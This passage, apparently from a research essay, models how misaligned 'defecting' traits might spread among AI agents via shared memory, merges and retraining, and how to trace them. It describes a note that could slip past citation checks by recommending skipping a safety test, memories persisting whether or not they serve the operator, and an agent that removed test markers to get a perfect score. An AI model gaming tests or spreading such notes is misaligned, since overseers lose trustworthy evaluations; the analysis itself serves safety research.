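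Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews many sessions and writes lessons from them into memory, released as a research preview in May 2026. It resembles a pooled update, except that it changes text instead of weights. Among other things, it looks for workflows that agents converge on, so it would probably pick up a common habit more readily than a rare one. Developers can review its changes first or let it update the memory automatically.

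GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, shares memories between agents that do different jobs. An agent that reviews code can store a fact about a project, citing the lines of code that support it, and an agent that writes code can use that fact later (GitHub, 2026). In a live comparison, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had these memories and 83% when it didn't. GitHub turned the feature on by default for Pro and Pro+ users in March 2026, as a public preview (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

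Several of Copilot's rules should reduce the transfer rate β. Agents can use a stored fact about a project only in that project, and a user's stored preferences carry over between projects but apply only to that user's sessions. Both rules limit the number of agents that can read each stored item. Agents also check the cited code before they rely on a fact about a project, which should make them less likely to adopt a false one. When GitHub planted false facts whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, the agents caught the contradiction in every test case.

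A defecting note could be harder to catch. For example, a note that recommends skipping a slow safety test could cite the real test file. Checking the citation would confirm that the test exists, but not that skipping it is wise.

Copilot also deletes memories that go unused for 28 days, but successful use can reset the timer, according to GitHub's documentation. In the January 2026 design, agents stored useful memories again to refresh their dates, and new sessions received the most recent ones. A memory that agents kept finding useful could therefore last indefinitely and stay among those given to new sessions, whether or not it served the operator.

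All these features change stored text. Training on models' output is also common, and Gilestro cites documented alignment pipelines in which over 98% of the data is synthetic. But synthetic data doesn't have to come from deployed instances, so that figure doesn't show whether a habit one customer's agent picks up can reach the next model's weights.

### Counting individuals and generations

The formulas for fixation use the number of individuals, N, which for deployed assistants depends on where the trait is stored. If the trait is in the weights, a thousand sessions running on the same weights count as one individual, and the trait has no competing variant until the provider releases a second version. If the trait is in a shared memory, each note is an individual, and there may be 10,000 notes. In Gilestro's model of training, each training example is an individual.

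Each model published on Hugging Face can naturally be counted as an individual, but very few become parents. In the network that Wei and colleagues built, roughly 624,000 models have a recorded parent, but only 29,286 of those (under 5%) have recorded descendants. The number of descendants also varies widely between models. According to a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen models alone have 151,448 derivatives. Merging two of these derivatives would not remove a trait that both had inherited from Qwen.

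With so few parents, chance should matter far more than the number of models suggests. This is only partly drift because luck persists, as Neher pointed out about interference, and a popular model tends to stay popular. Wei and colleagues scored each model from −1, if developers over the next 90 days kept building on its parent, to +1, if they switched to the new model. The average was −0.53, meaning that developers tended to keep building on the parent.

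These lineages are also short. By the earlier rule, a favoured variant becomes common after about ln(N)/s generations. Among 1.86 million models, it would need a copying advantage of about 36% to become common within 40 generations. Even then it could not reach fixation, because old models stay on the site. By contrast, a company that replaces the weights behind its whole service can bring a trait to fixation in one update.

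It is unclear how a defecting trait affects copying on Hugging Face. Larger models were somewhat more likely to draw developers away from their parent models, but Wei and colleagues did not measure the models' behaviour, so their data can't be used to estimate s for defection.

### When variation is not blind

Kimura's formula gives the chance that a variant will spread once it has arisen. AI systems can also change in a chosen direction and pass the change on. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes.

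In their model, every individual chooses action A or action B. In each generation, A succeeds for everyone with probability p, and otherwise B does. Individuals that chose the successful action leave m offspring, and the rest leave none. If members of a lineage choose A with probability f, the lineage's expected log growth per generation is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. A lineage that always chose A would grow fastest while A kept succeeding, but it would die out the first time B did. The growth that a lineage loses by having some other f is

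R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In the main example, p jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 when only one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. The table gives the average time for the population's lost growth to fall to 1% of its initial value.

| Mechanism | How behaviour changes | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Selection among fixed behaviours | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Selection, plus inherited learning that closes 10% of the remaining gap per generation | 22 |
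| Agent-directed | The same, after a search step that closes a random share of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |

Training resembles the Lamarckian case whenever an instance's retrained weights pass to its successors. With these values of p, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8% of the gap per generation. The model also assumes that every attempt at improvement moves in the intended direction.

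The behaviour that lineages learn depends on the evaluator. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.6 but the evaluator rewards 0.55. The learning lineages soon settle near 0.55, and Lo and Zhao prove that more search only gets them there faster. The population can still recover, because the rare lineage at 0.6 leaves more descendants. But their formula gives that lineage an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation, so it would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

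An AI population might not recover even that slowly. The correction works only if copying depends on real results, but an operator might use the same flawed evaluator to train instances and to choose which ones to copy. The correct lineage must also stay separate. If the operator averaged all the lineages' weights, the correct one would contribute only a ten-thousandth of the result, and no intact copy of it would remain to select.

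Lo and Zhao describe a real system in which search found a way to exploit the evaluator. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect made-up tool use. Averaging would not dilute such a trait if many lineages found it separately.

### Tracing a defecting trait

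None of these studies tracks a defecting trait as it spreads through exchange until every model in the population carries it. The repository studies rely on labels that developers supply, so they can't distinguish a deceptive model with an ordinary label from any other model. Tracking such a trait would require behavioural tests of parent and child models and a reliable record of which parents contributed to each merge.

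Researchers can recover part of that record from the weights. The tool by Bin Adil and Aamir reads a small sample of a model's weights and compares it with the same positions in possible parents. In a test on 15 models, it correctly named the parent of all 13 that had one among the candidates. For a merge, it looks for the shares βᵢ that best fit

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

where y is the sample from the merged model, x₀ the sample from the common base and xᵢ the sample from each parent. Subtracting the base matters because models fine-tuned from it are nearly identical overall, and only their changes tell them apart. For one public merge, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the published ones.

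Training after a merge makes the parent models harder to identify. The tool's score for evidence of merging is near 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge that was trained further, and about 0.25 for an ordinary fine-tune. The tool also can't detect training on another model's output, so it would miss a preference passed on through lists of numbers.

Exchange through shared memory can be traced more directly, because Anthropic records which session made each change to a memory store and its event logs include what each agent read. A developer could use these records to follow a note from one agent to the next, then test whether the agents that read it behaved differently afterwards. But Anthropic may delete old versions of a memory after 30 days, so anyone tracking a slow spread would have to export them first.
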